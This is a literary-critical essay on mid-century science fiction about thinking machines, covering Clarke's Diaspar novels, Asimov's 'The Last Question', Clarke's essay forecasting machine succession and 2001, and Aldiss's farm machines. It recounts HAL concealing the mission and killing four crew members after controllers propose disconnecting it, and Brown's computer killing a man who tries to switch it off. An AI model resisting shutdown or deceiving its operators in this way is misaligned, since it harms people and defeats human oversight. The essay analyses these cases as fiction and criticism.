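Clarke did give people a choice in his other novel of these years, *Against the Fall of Night*. He had written a fragment of it by 1935, when he was seventeen, and he kept returning to it. EBSCO's *Against the Fall of Night by Arthur C. Clarke* dates the magazine version to 1948, the Gnome Press book to 1953, and the much longer rewrite, *The City and the Stars*, to 1956. Clarke later called the rewrite the definitive version.

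Both versions take place in Diaspar, a closed city on an Earth that has lost its oceans. Everyone there believes that alien Invaders once drove humanity back from the stars and will return if anyone leaves. In the 1948 version, the people of Diaspar are immortals who have almost stopped having children, and the hero, Alvin, is the first child born in seven thousand years. In the 1956 version, Clarke worked out how a city could stay the same for a billion years.

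In this version, a citizen lives for about a thousand years, then reviews his memories and chooses which to keep. He walks into the Hall of Creation, where his body dissolves. The city's Memory Banks store the exact structure of his body and the memories he chose. Perhaps a hundred thousand years later, the Central Computer builds him a new adult body, and he gradually remembers his earlier lives. About one citizen in a hundred is awake at any time, and the Computer keeps changing the mixture so people do not meet the same neighbours in every life. The Memory Banks also store a record of the city itself, which the machines use to restore walls and streets as they begin to wear.

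Clarke's citizens leave the body many times and always return to it. They assume that the man who walks out of the Hall is the man who walked in, and nobody in the book seriously disputes this. They have art, friendship and love affairs, and can enter artificial adventures that feel real, but they cannot leave the city. They have the same terror of the outside as Simak's Jerome Webster, and have had it for far longer. Alvin does not share it, because he has never lived before. The founders instructed the Computer to create such a person now and then, in case the city ever needed to change.

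Huntington notes that the Central Computer never gets in Alvin's way, as a tyrant would, and helps him once he has learned how to use it. It also keeps working, unlike the machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose failure kills the people who depend on it. Huntington also contrasts Diaspar with the dying city of Campbell's "Twilight", where the remedy was a better machine. Diaspar is in no danger, and its machine could hardly be better, yet Clarke calls its people sick. The curiosity and daring that built the city have become useless because the builders succeeded.

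Alvin finds a forgotten underground railway and takes it to Lys, the only other place where people survive. Lys is green, and its people are telepaths who live in villages. They bring up children, age and die, and they prefer their short lives to Diaspar's endless repetition. But they are as afraid of strangers as Diaspar's people are, and they protect themselves by erasing the memories of visitors who want to go home. A robot that had belonged to a religious teacher from another planet helps Alvin escape this and leads him to the teacher's buried spaceship. He and a friend from Lys fly to a group of seven stars at the centre of the galaxy, where they meet Vanamonde among ruins.

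Vanamonde is a bodiless mind with enormous powers and memories older than any human record, but it behaves like a child and attaches itself to Alvin because it believes its makers have come back. The scholars of Lys question it at length and find that the history everyone learned is false. The Invaders never came. Humans had barely reached the edge of the solar system when they met minds so superior to their own that they went home and spent millions of years improving themselves. They then joined a civilization that filled the galaxy and proposed its greatest experiment, which was to build a pure intellect independent of matter.

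The first result was the Mad Mind, which ravaged the galaxy until its makers imprisoned it in an artificial star, the Black Sun. Campbell's F-2 also failed with its first mind of pure force, though that mind did less damage. The second attempt produced Vanamonde, who was friendly. Before Vanamonde could mature, most of the galaxy's inhabitants left to meet another civilization on the far side of the universe. The timid stayed behind, and some of them built Diaspar and invented the myth of the Invaders.

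Huntington calls Vanamonde a human creation, though humans were only one of the peoples who made it. It is still the closest thing in these novels to a benevolent machine heir, since people deliberately designed it, it bears them no grudge, and it will outlast them. But Alvin cannot make sense of its thoughts, which sound to him like a thousand voices shouting in a cave. He does not want to become like it, and he decides not to search for the people who left. He sends his ship after them with the robot as its pilot, carrying a message that humanity is waiting on Earth and hopes to be worthy of them when they return. He stays on Earth to bring back the oceans. The people of Diaspar and Lys, who have begun to talk to each other, will have to work out how to live together.

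This ending disappoints Huntington, who thinks it makes Alvin's travels partly irrelevant. Humanity is back where it started, with a planet to repair and no idea what comes next. But the travels did disprove the false history that had kept the people of Diaspar inside their city. They are now free to have children, make mistakes and leave, a future that the parents in *Childhood's End* are denied. The Black Sun will eventually fail, and when the stars are dead Vanamonde will have to face the Mad Mind, whether or not any humans are left.

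## Asimov's "The Last Question", 1956

"The Last Question" appeared in the same year as Clarke's *The City and the Stars*. Clarke left Vanamonde waiting for the stars to go out, and Asimov's story follows a computer past that point. It covers ten trillion years in about ten magazine pages. By the end, humanity has merged into the computer, which is still working on a problem that two half-drunk technicians gave it to settle a five-dollar bet.

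Robert Lowndes printed the story in the November 1956 issue of *Science Fiction Quarterly*, a twenty-five-cent magazine with advertisements for radio repair courses and toy machine guns. The cover featured "Deus Ex Machina", a novelette about a holy war. Asimov taught biochemistry at Boston University until 1958, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*, so he did not have to live on what magazines paid.

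### Entropy and the five-dollar bet

A cup of hot tea in a cool room gives up heat until the tea and the room are equally warm. All the energy is still there, but it can no longer run a small engine, as it could in principle while the tea was hotter than the room. Entropy measures how far this levelling has gone. When an amount of heat Q leaves something at absolute temperature T, its entropy falls by Q/T, and when the heat arrives somewhere else, the entropy there rises by Q divided by the temperature there. Suppose 1,000 joules leave the surface of the Sun, at about 5,800 degrees above absolute zero, and warm the Earth, at about 290. The Sun's entropy falls by roughly 0.2 joules per degree and the Earth's rises by roughly 3.4, so the total goes up.

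According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system closed to the outside never decreases. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it but raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. Nearly everything that happens on Earth depends on the temperature difference between the hot stars and the cold space around them. Heat death is the state in which no such differences remain, so no usable energy is left and nothing more can happen.

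The first scene takes place on May 21, 2061, after Multivac, a giant computer, has worked out how to collect the Sun's power and beam it to the whole Earth from a station in orbit. Two of its attendants, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, slip away from the celebrations to drink. Adell says that humanity now has all the energy it can use, forever. Lupov, who is in a contrary mood, points out that the Sun will last only twenty billion years. (Asimov changed this to ten billion in a later text of the story.) He adds that moving to another star won't help, because the others will burn out too. He compares this plan to sheltering from the rain under a tree and expecting to run to a dry one when the first is soaked.

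Adell bets that people may be able to build things up again someday, and asks Multivac. Asimov gives two versions of the question. The first is whether mankind will ever be able to make the dead Sun young again without spending energy. The second, which he offers as simpler, is how anyone could massively decrease the net entropy of the universe. The word "net" rules out lowering entropy in one place by raising it elsewhere, such as using up a thousand other stars to restore the Sun. The second version also presupposes that the decrease is possible. Multivac's lights stop flashing, then it prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". By morning both men have hangovers and have forgotten the incident.

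### The seven scenes

The computer and its users change together over the story. From the third scene on, much of the computer lies in or works through hyperspace, a standard science fiction invention that lets ships and signals take shortcuts outside ordinary space.

| When | The computer | The humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2061 | Multivac, miles long and underground | Mortal, living on Earth |
| More than a thousand years later | Microvac, a metal rod as long as a family's spaceship | Mortal, settling other stars |
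| About 20,000 years after 2061 | Galactic AC, a thousand feet across, on a small world of its own | Immortal, and about to fill the Galaxy |
| Undated | Universal AC, a two-foot globe with the rest in hyperspace | Minds that roam space while their bodies lie dormant |
| At least a hundred billion years later | Cosmic AC, entirely in hyperspace | One mind, called Man, with countless sleeping bodies |
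| After ten trillion years | AC | The last minds, fusing with AC one by one |
| After the end of time | AC | Nobody |

In the second scene, Jerrodd and Jerrodine are moving to a planet called X-23 with their two small daughters. Jerrodd mentions that even the stars run down, and when one of the girls asks what entropy is, he reminds her of her toy robot, which also ran down. She suggests a new power unit. He explains that the stars are the power units, and both girls start to cry. To calm them, he asks the ship's Microvac how to turn the stars back on and tells it to print the reply, which is the usual one, that there is insufficient data for a meaningful answer. To get the girls to bed, he lies that the machine will take care of everything when the time comes, which turns out to be true. He then destroys the printed reply.

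In the third scene, VJ-23X and MQ-17J look about twenty but are about two hundred years old. They are writing a report on overcrowding, which has become urgent because the Galactic AC has abolished old age. MQ-17J complains that this success has undone all the computer's others, though he is unwilling to give up his own life to help. When he asks whether anyone can reverse entropy, VJ-23X objects that nobody can turn smoke and ash back into a tree. Living trees do something very like this when they build wood out of carbon dioxide and minerals. They need sunlight to do it, and the Sun produces more entropy than the tree removes, so VJ-23X's example holds only once there are no stars left.

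In the fourth scene, Zee Prime, a mind drifting between galaxies, meets another called Dee Sub Wun, and they wonder which galaxy people first came from. The Universal AC shows them the galaxy, which looks like all the others. Humanity's original sun has died and become a white dwarf, but the computer had built a new world for the bodies there in time, so nobody died. Zee Prime is still upset, because he realizes that his own body will die when the universe runs out of energy. He is the first person in the story to ask the question out of fear. After hearing the answer, he goes home and begins gathering hydrogen to make a small star.

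By the fifth scene Man has a trillion trillion trillion bodies, all tended by perfect machines. Man asks whether the problem of reversing entropy might be insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, and the Cosmic AC replies that no problem is. Science Fiction Quarterly printed a version of this reply above the story as a motto. The general claim is false, because mathematicians have proved that nobody can square a circle with a ruler and compasses, and that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The computer's optimism is more plausible for entropy. Physicists regard the second law of thermodynamics as statistical. A cup of cold tea could in principle reheat itself if all its molecules happened to move the right way, so reversing entropy is overwhelmingly unlikely but not a contradiction, as squaring the circle is.

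Man's last mind asks once more in the sixth scene, gets the same answer and fuses with AC. Jaffe (2019), in *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, counts seven askings, the last successful, but only the first six scenes have a questioner. In the seventh, AC has no more facts to collect, so it spends a "timeless interval" comparing the ones it has in every possible way, and finds out how to reverse entropy. It has nobody to tell, so it decides to answer by demonstration. It says, "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" and there is light.

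### How each computer gives way to the next

In 2061, Multivac adjusts and corrects itself because people are too slow to do it. Adell and Lupov have only a vague idea of its general plan, but later characters understand their computers even less. Jerrodd knows almost nothing about his Microvac and has nearly forgotten what the "ac" in its name means. (It stands for "analog computer" in the magazine version and "automatic computer" in some later texts.) MQ-17J wonders whether he will ever see the Galactic AC. By Zee Prime's time, no human has helped make a Universal AC within living memory. Man could not understand the Cosmic AC's size or nature even if someone explained them.

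Each Universal AC works for a million years or more, collecting what it needs to design a better one. It then builds that successor, which absorbs its data and its individuality. Every computer in the line accepts this. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", earlier computers also helped to design the Machines, which became secret rulers. AC's ancestors have great power over people, since they run the life support for people's bodies and ration the last energy in the universe, but Asimov never shows them using that power to get their own way.

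Each computer inherits the question from its predecessor, along with everything else. The Cosmic AC remembers that people asked its predecessors the question many times, and in the last scene answering it is AC's only reason for existing. AC "might not release his consciousness" until it has an answer, which sounds more like an obligation than a wish. Unlike Campbell's machines in "Night", which preferred to leave their last problem unsolved, AC solves its own, and the solution gives it a universe to make.

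People also begin to talk about the computer differently. In the magazine text, Jerrodd's daughter tells him to "ask it", while Zee Prime calls the Universal AC "him". In the last scene of that text, the narrator calls Adell a half-drunken "computer", a word that could still mean a person who did calculations for a living. A later text has "technician" instead. The phrase is part of a comparison in which Multivac is less beside AC than one man was beside Man, so machines have outgrown their beginnings by even more than people have.

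### Checking the sums

In the third scene MQ-17J supports his pessimism with figures. Humanity doubles every ten years and will fill the Galaxy in five, which would make the Galaxy about 71 per cent full already. In the hundred years after that, ten doublings will fill 2^10, or 1,024, galaxies, and MQ-17J correctly puts this at a thousand. But he then allows a thousand years to fill a million galaxies, which would take only about twenty doublings, or two hundred years. After a thousand years people would need 2^100 galaxies, a number with thirty-one digits. The hundred billion galaxies that VJ-23X mentions would take about 365 years to fill, not ten thousand.

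MQ-17J mistakenly multiplies the number of galaxies by a thousand whenever the time gets ten times longer. Territory grows that way when people spread in every direction at a steady speed, because the volume of a sphere increases with the cube of its radius, but a population that keeps doubling soon outgrows such a sphere. The correct figures would have made his report much more alarming, since both men can expect to be alive when the universe is full.

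In the story, humanity uses two "sunpower units" a year, and the Galaxy gives out a thousand. Growing from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings, or ninety years if demand only keeps pace with population, which doubles every ten years. MQ-17J says that demand is growing faster than that, so one galaxy's output could be enough for ninety years at most. But each new galaxy also adds a thousand units, and its population would need fewer than three at the present rate per person. MQ-17J's conclusion that energy will run out before galaxies do is therefore right only if each person's consumption doubles at least every forty years or so. Asimov does not define the unit, but it cannot be the output of our Sun, because the Galaxy shines with the light of billions of suns.

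None of this affects the plot. A population that doubles at any steady rate would fill a finite universe in a tiny fraction of the story's ten trillion years, and by the fourth scene hardly anyone new is being born. Some of the astronomy is still roughly right. Lupov gives the stars a trillion years, but the narrator gives them ten trillion, which is closer to what astronomers now expect for the smallest ones. The Universal AC is wrong about the Sun, which is not the kind of star that goes nova. It should swell, shed its outer layers and shrink into a white dwarf without exploding.

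The ending is harder to reconcile with physics. Heat death would leave matter and energy in existence, spread thin and cold, as they are in the sixth scene, but the seventh opens after matter, energy, space and time have all ended. AC also keeps thinking with no usable energy left, though every real computer needs power and gives off heat. Asimov avoids both difficulties by putting AC in hyperspace and making it out of something that is neither matter nor energy. The second law applies to closed systems, and a universe with AC outside it is not closed, so its entropy could fall if entropy rose at least as much in hyperspace. But AC would then be working like a very large refrigerator, which Adell's word "net" was meant to rule out. Asimov does not say whether hyperspace can run down too.

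### "Not a loss but a gain"

The narrator says that as people fuse with AC, each loses its mental identity in a way that is "somehow not a loss but a gain". No character says this, and nobody who has fused describes the experience. The last mind is still free to wait, and before fusing it looks at the dead universe and asks whether this is the end. A narrator is harder to doubt than a character like Clarke's Karellen, since readers normally accept a narrator's claims as true within the story. But this narrator gives no reason for the verdict, as the word "somehow" suggests. It is also unclear who gains, since fusion might enlarge the people or only AC.

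The earlier scenes are consistent with the narrator's view that merging with the machine is a gain. People had given up most of their individuality long before they joined it. Zee Prime forgets Dee Sub Wun as soon as they stop talking, and does not care which galaxy the other's body is in. By the fifth scene all minds melt into each other and nobody seems to mind. AC therefore completes a change that humans began among themselves. Asimov was much less sure that such a change was for the better when he wrote "Eyes Do More Than See" (1965), about beings of pure energy who remember having bodies.

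A sentence in the seventh scene is stronger evidence against the narrator. When AC finds the answer, there is "now no man" to give it to. If human minds were alive inside AC, they would have learned the answer when AC did. The narrator may mean only that there was no man outside AC, and that the people inside did not need to be told. But the narrator has just said that after the last fusion "only AC existed", which would be a strange description if a trillion trillion trillion people had survived inside it.

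The story ends when the light appears, so the reader sees nobody in the new universe. The one hint that somebody will exist there comes when AC has no one to tell its answer to. The narrator says that the demonstration "would take care of that, too", which must mean that it will produce somebody to receive the answer. Jaffe thinks that AC has nowhere to report its results, and finds in this a kind of inhuman happiness, free of any wish to preserve the past. That describes AC's position just before it speaks, but it leaves out the narrator's hint. If people do appear, they will have no memory of Adell or Jerrodd and will not know that their universe is the answer to a question, and they will presumably face the eventual death of their own sun.

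### God, resources and ideology

The story's last lines come from the first chapter of Genesis, and Asimov prepares for them from the start. The world switches to sunpower on May 14, when humanity steps "into the light". Adell asks his question seven days later, and the story has seven scenes. Near the end, Asimov uses the biblical phrase "came to pass", and AC "brooded" over Chaos much as the Spirit broods over the abyss in *Paradise Lost*. Jaffe calls AC an "Author-God" who has read everything and has no readers left.

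The story reminded James Wallace Harris (Classics of Science Fiction, *Group Read 27*, 2021) of an old cartoon in which two scientists ask a huge computer whether there is a God, and it answers that there is now. A reader who also remembered the cartoon thought it had almost certainly been on a page related to Fredric Brown's 264-word story "Answer" (1954). In Brown's story, a computer gives much the same reply and immediately strikes down a man who tries to switch it off. Asimov's AC does not claim to be God and wants nothing from anyone, and it creates a universe because a technician once asked it a question.

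Asimov did not believe in God, but he disliked calling himself an atheist because the word defined him by what he rejected. In remarks quoted in Flashbak's *The Last Question*, he preferred "rationalist" and considered God a subject outside reason that a rationalist need neither attack nor defend. The story's ending fits this view, since the world's maker is a machine that people built out of relays and circuits. In a headnote to *The Last Question*, Asimov wrote that he had set himself a second task besides covering trillions of years, but he would not name it for fear of spoiling the plot. The obvious guess is that he wanted to give the first words of Genesis a rational cause.

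The story may also suggest a cause for our own universe. Lupov mentions "the original cosmic explosion, whatever that was", and the ending may lead readers to suspect that an earlier AC caused it. Cooperman's *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* describes the story as a continual loop. Asimov leaves this open, and a loop would not explain how the first cycle began.

Harris calls the story the most hubristic statement anyone has made about mankind. He thinks it expresses the basic creed of science fiction, that humanity will go on whatever happens, finding new planets, building new stars and finally making a new universe. He finds this positive but wonders whether it is healthy. His criticism assumes that humanity survives. If the fused minds are gone, the story is about a human project that outlasts humans, who are as mortal as Lupov thought.

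Other readers have been more interested in the story's politics. Slap Happy Larry's *The Last Question by Isaac Asimov* reads it as a story about the fallacy of the magic porridge pot, the belief that there will always be more of everything. This fits Adell, and also Jerrodd, who assumes that his great-grandchildren will move on when X-23 fills up. But somebody in each scene recognizes the fallacy, and the universe is in fact renewed at the end. The same review remarks that Asimov could imagine every kind of future except one with equality between the sexes. Jerrodd's wife, Jerrodine, and their daughters have names made from his, and Jerrodine's role is to be sad about leaving Earth and to put the children to bed.

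A University of Liverpool anthology connects the story with the interest 1950s scientists and engineers took in pooling resources internationally. Multivac and its single power station reflect that interest, but the Microvacs do not, since every family can have one. By the third scene, people have gone back to sharing a single computer, which they reach through two-inch cubes in their pockets.

Cooperman's political reading focuses on the computer itself. She draws on the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who held that people live inside ideology without being able to see where it began, and that it makes them what they are partly by addressing them by name. In her reading, Multivac stands for ideology, and humans grow more dependent on it as their material lives shrink. Her best evidence is that the characters' names come to sound like names for equipment, changing from Alexander Adell to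 Jerrodette II and then to VJ-23X. She also sees the ending as a way out of ideology, because AC's last words create something new.

Her argument is weaker when she blames Multivac's management of resources for the eventual destruction of life. The stars would have died anyway, and humanity would have faced the end much sooner without the computer, which saves energy and moves people to new worlds before their suns fail. The names do not all support her either, since the last human one, Man, is the least mechanical in the story. But she is right that people stop being able to do anything important for themselves, and that nobody in the story regards this as a problem.

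### What Asimov thought of it

Asimov called "The Last Question" by far his favourite of his own stories. In the 1970s he explained that the idea came to him all at once and he wrote it "in white-heat" with hardly a word to change. According to Flashbak, he first came to think of it as his best after Michigan State University's planetarium adapted it in 1966, with Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*, as the reader. Other planetariums wanted the show, and in a letter of May 10, 1972, Asimov allowed one in Denver to present it for a royalty.

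Asimov also liked the story's peculiar effect on readers. They kept writing to ask for the title of a story they thought he might have written. They remembered the ending, and the story was nearly always "The Last Question". When a desperate man telephoned long-distance and began to explain that he could not remember a title, Asimov interrupted and told him what it was.

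## Clarke on machines as the next stage of evolution, 1962–1968

Asimov wrote a story about a computer that outlasts humanity. Clarke went further in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book of essays on the limits of technology, and forecast that machines would replace people. The essays first appeared in *Playboy*. According to reading notes on the book, the one about machines, "The Obsolescence of Man", ran in the July 1961 issue.

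In the book's introduction, Clarke promises only to mark the boundaries within which the future must lie. He is much less cautious in the chapter on machines, where he writes that "the machine is going to take over". He revised the book three times. In *Quotes*, Arsov (2025) gives long extracts from the 1999 text and notes where they differ from the first edition. Most of the changes in the machine chapter are updated examples.

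### The argument of "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke begins with an ape-like animal that discovered, about a million years ago, that it could pick up sticks and stones. A creature with a sharp flint no longer needed large canine teeth, but it did need to stand upright and have clever hands. Over many generations, using tools turned ape-men into humans, and the ape-men died out. Clarke therefore concludes that tools invented man. He quotes the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who traced the whole trend of human evolution to the success of the simplest tools.

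Clarke argues that the newest tool can think, or soon will. People object that a machine can only do what its designers planned. Clarke responds by citing Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener held that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations, and that even a machine people could understand in principle might act too fast for them to criticize it in time.

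Clarke then discusses a neurophysiologist's claim from the 1950s that an electronic brain would be as big as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. That estimate was based on vacuum tubes, which the transistor was already replacing. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, and Clarke infers that a computer equal to a human brain would not need to be bigger than a matchbox.

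Clarke also argues that flesh is a poor material for precision instruments. He describes the eye as a camera made of water and jelly, and notes that if you stare at the middle letter of the word "photography", both ends blur. He adds that the body uses most of its energy to rebuild itself. Clarke grants that intelligence could only have begun in living things, since a lifeless planet could hardly have produced computers from its ore. But he thinks intelligence may later exist without life, and perhaps without matter.

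His last premise is that machines are better suited to space than people are. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, the part where people can live without protection would be about as big as an atom. Machines tolerate cold and vacuum, and can wait out journeys that last centuries. Clarke also believes that intelligence grows through struggle, so he expects real genius to flourish in space while the dullards stay at home. He considers an intermediate stage in which people join their nervous systems to machines, as Bernal had proposed in 1929, and experience being a submarine or a spaceship. But he expects the living part to become a hindrance eventually.

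The comparison with the ape-men holds in one important respect, since nobody planned their replacement and none of them would have gained at any stage by giving up stone tools. People could hand their thinking over to machines in the same way, through a long series of sensible decisions.

The analogy with the ape-men fails when Clarke applies it to humanity's heir. The ape-men were replaced by their own descendants, not by their stone tools, and every generation had children much like itself. Clarke acknowledges the difference and calls it a twist in the plot, but that resemblance between generations is what made the first replacement so painless. The ape-men's history is a better precedent for the partnership of people and machines, which Clarke expects to be temporary. His picture of Neanderthals complaining about the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, with his ugly vertical forehead, is closer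 to what he predicts and much less comforting.

Clarke's argument about space is also incomplete. He gives good reasons to expect machines to explore the stars, but if the dullards remain on Earth, humanity survives. He writes that machines may one day think humankind off the face of the Earth, but he doesn't explain how this would happen.

### Whether replacement would be good

Clarke spends most of the chapter arguing that machines will probably replace humans, and the last few paragraphs arguing that people should not mind. He says that no individual lives forever, so a species has no reason to expect to. He borrows Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and thinks that being the rope is a noble purpose. He believes that cooperation increases with intelligence, and that people who expect machines to be hostile are projecting their own jungle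 instincts onto them. He is not troubled even by the prospect that humans might end up as pampered specimens in a planet-sized museum, which resembles Bernal's human zoo.

These reasons are much weaker than the technical ones. People often accept their own deaths because others will carry on what they cared about, but human extinction removes that consolation unless the machines care about the same things. Clarke supports the link between intelligence and kindness with little more than a joke about outboard motors, which are stupid and seem malevolent. His own example of the whales even counts against his argument. They went back to an easy life in the sea and let their large brains idle, and he wonders whether they made the right choice.

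Another chapter of the same book ends by listing "beauty and wisdom, laughter and love" as the only things that really matter. In "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke gives the machines intelligence, which may lead to wisdom, but he does not ask whether they will have the other three. He does say that the human point of view will not be the most important one for much longer. But if it is not the right standard, he needs another one for calling the machines superhuman, and he offers only ability.

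### The 1964 broadcast

Clarke repeated the forecast on the BBC science series *Horizon*, in a programme that Giant Freakin Robot's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicted The Future From 1964, And Did Pretty Well* dates to September 21, 1964. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, transcribes the passage, which some people now find threatening. Clarke said that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines descended from the computers of the day, not men or monkeys. He mentioned monkeys because he also foresaw trained monkey servants, according to Open Culture's *In 1964, Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Internet, 3D Printers* (2014). He called the computers of the day complete morons, but said they would start to think within another generation and eventually outthink their makers.

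Clarke saw no reason to find this depressing, and thought people should regard it "as a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things". He believed that organic evolution had about come to its end and that mechanical evolution would be thousands of times faster. A slightly different version appeared in the BBC's magazine *The Listener* that October.

Clarke told a television audience that being superseded was an honour, and his phrase "higher things" is a judgment of value. But he did not say that machines would kill anyone or that people should hurry the process along. He also said only that humans "presume" they are an improvement on the Neanderthals. He was mistaken in saying that we had superseded the Cro-Magnons too, since they were early members of our own species.

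### *2001* and the makers of the monoliths

By then Clarke was already working on a film. In his memoir *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, which includes discarded drafts, he recalls that the director Stanley Kubrick wrote to him in the spring of 1964, wanting to make the "proverbial good science-fiction movie". Clarke chose "The Sentinel", his story about an alien object on the Moon, as their starting point. He had written it over Christmas 1948 for a BBC competition, in which it did not place. Dangerous Minds' *Predictions about the year 2000 by Arthur C. Clarke from 1964* quotes his log for May 31, which records a plan, later dropped, to drive seventeen aliens, all featureless black pyramids, down Fifth Avenue in open cars.

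The first draft opened with a history of space exploration in which a robot reaches Mars before any astronaut. A boulder in its path gets up on stumpy legs and moves aside. The robot has found life on another planet but does not detect it, and it rolls on and gets stuck in a canyon. As in the essay, a machine goes first, though this one cannot think.

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in April 1968 and the novel in July. Clarke wrote the book alongside the screenplay, and in his note to the sequel, *2010*, he recalls revising the manuscript after seeing scenes Kubrick had shot from an earlier version. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *2001* says Clarke finished the novel two years before the film's release and Kubrick delayed its publication. It also calls the film's last moments entirely unintelligible without Clarke's text.

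Clarke's *2001* (1968) begins with the argument about tools but changes it. Three million years ago, a tribe of man-apes is starving on a plain full of game that it has never thought of eating. A transparent slab appears by the river, takes control of their bodies and makes them practise tying grass and throwing stones. It shows the cleverest, Moon-Watcher, visions of a well-fed family until he becomes discontented, and it alters his brain. After one man-ape dies during a lesson, the slab stays dark the next night to analyse its mistake, then resumes. The man-apes learn to kill pigs, then a leopard, and finally the leader of the tribe across the stream.

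The ape-men in the essay discovered tools by themselves, but those in the novel were unlikely to, so a machine had to teach them. Clarke had written that tools invented man, and in the novel this is almost literally true, since a machine made humans.

The slab's builders were flesh and blood, and felt awe and loneliness when they looked at the stars. They found nothing in the galaxy more precious than mind, so they encouraged it wherever it appeared, and sometimes weeded it as farmers do. When their machines became better than their bodies, they moved first their brains and then only their thoughts into metal and plastic. Clarke writes, "They no longer built spaceships. They were spaceships." They soon learned to store knowledge in the structure of space itself and turned into pure energy, while their empty metal bodies twitched and crumbled on a thousand worlds. They still remember that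 they began in the slime of a warm sea, and still watch over their ancestors' experiments. Clarke reused the account almost word for word in *3001: The Final Odyssey*, where the bodies are of metal and gemstone.

Kubrick held similar views. He told *Playboy* in 1968 that very old species might have progressed from biological life to immortal machines, and then to beings of energy and spirit.

The builders in the novel avoid the main difficulty in Clarke's essay, that machines replace their makers, by becoming machines themselves. Nobody is left behind as a museum specimen or has to wonder whether the heirs will share the old values. Clarke assumes, as he did with the citizens of Diaspar, that a copied thought belongs to the person who first had it.

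### HAL

The computer HAL 9000 runs *Discovery*, a ship bound for Saturn (Jupiter in the film). David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three other men are in hibernation. HAL and the hibernating men know that the purpose of the voyage is to follow a signal that a monolith on the Moon sent towards Saturn, but HAL has orders to keep this from Bowman and Poole. Kubrick's advisers on machines like HAL included Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good.

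In the novel, the breakdown comes from a conflict between these orders and HAL's design. HAL was built to report accurately, and concealing the truth makes it feel something like guilt. It begins to make errors, and wrongly predicts the failure of a part that keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth. When the controllers monitoring HAL's performance from Earth suggest disconnecting it, HAL takes this for death, because it has never slept and does not know that one can wake up. It kills Poole with a small spacecraft and lets the air out of the ship, which kills the sleeping crew members. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter, puts on a spacesuit and removes HAL's higher functions one block at a time. Kubrick gave a different cause in an interview with Joseph Gelmis. He thought HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

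HAL fits part of Clarke's essay, in which he wrote that it is easy to guess who would start a war between men and machines, implying that men would. Officials on Earth gave HAL an order that it could not reconcile with its design, and it bears the crew no malice. But the essay treats malice as the only danger. HAL is highly intelligent and was cooperative until the conflict began, yet it kills four people because it fears for its life. Clarke had assumed that machines would lack the instincts people inherited from the jungle.

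Clarke did not condemn machine minds in general because of HAL's killings. Soon after them, the novel turns to biologists who expect people to replace their bodies part by part. They think even the brain could be replaced, because electronic intelligence has shown that consciousness does not need one. Even HAL is therefore part of the evidence for the next stage of evolution. The biologists hope that a complete union of mind and machine will end the conflict between them. A few go further and call the robot body a "stepping-stone" to spirit, a term Clarke had applied on television to human beings.

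### Bowman's change

Near Saturn, Bowman flies down to a huge monolith, which opens and carries him across the galaxy to a hotel suite that the monolith's makers have copied from television broadcasts. He falls asleep there. Something draws out his memories in reverse order and stores them, and he becomes a being of energy in the form of an infant. This Star-Child returns to Earth and sets off the nuclear weapons in orbit. Like Moon-Watcher after his first murder, he is master of the world and unsure what to do next.

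Huntington points out that Bowman leaves behind the fancy machines that fill most of the book because technology is trivial to the Star-Child and he no longer needs it. Huntington considers this a flaw in the novel's construction, since the ending discards what came before. He compares transcendence to divine grace, which fits Moon-Watcher and Bowman but not the aliens, who reached their final state by experiment. Bowman transcends without ever having a machine body, so only the aliens follow the route that Clarke laid out in his essays.

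*Clarke's Utopian Vision* finds *2001* more hopeful than *Childhood's End* because an odyssey ends with a return home, and the Star-Child comes back to lead humanity. When he explodes the warheads, he removes a threat to everyone but consults nobody, so his leadership is hard to judge.

### The essayist and the novelist

As an essayist, Clarke is brisk and enjoys shocking people. He calls the eye a lousy camera and says that a Stone Age philosopher who told his friends the truth about their future would have ended up in the cooking pot. In the novel *2001*, he spends far more time on what disappears. Moon-Watcher drags a corpse out to the hyenas without knowing it is his father's. HAL pleads with Bowman and sings "Daisy, Daisy" as its mind fails. None of Clarke's three novels of transcendence leaves the Earth to machines that people built, though he told readers and viewers to expect something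 very similar.

In old age, Clarke weakened his forecast. *Tomorrow's Explorers* (Clarke, 2003), his introduction to a book of photographs taken by space probes, reuses whole passages of "The Obsolescence of Man", but now the new tools "may" lead to humanity's extinction, or only to its irrelevance. It ends with the machines leaving for intergalactic space in search of new frontiers and humans regaining the solar system.

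## Machines that remember humanity in the fiction of 1958–1976

Clarke expected thinking machines to outgrow people and lose interest in them. In the same years, other writers imagined machines that go on thinking about people long after they have died or left. Some of these machines collect human relics or keep up a human religion, and one asks to be declared legally human.

### Servants without masters

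The American magazine *Infinity Science Fiction* printed "Who Can Replace a Man?", by the British writer Brian Aldiss, in June 1958. Author Wars' *But Who Can Replace a Man?* uses the slightly longer title found in some anthologies. In the story, a huge farm machine goes to fetch seed potatoes and finds the store locked, because the machine that unlocks it has had no orders. The last men have died of a "diet deficiency", after overfarming exhausted the soil. The machines, whose brains are graded from one to ten, with ten the lowest, do not know what a diet deficiency is.

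A radio operator with a class-two brain sets out with a party of machines to rule a city. The machines there are already fighting one another, so the party heads for empty country. On the way they crush a machine that follows them without permission and abandon others that break down. One of the machines thinks it would be better if men never came back. Then they meet a naked, starving man beside a stream. He tells them to get him food, and they call him master and hurry to obey.

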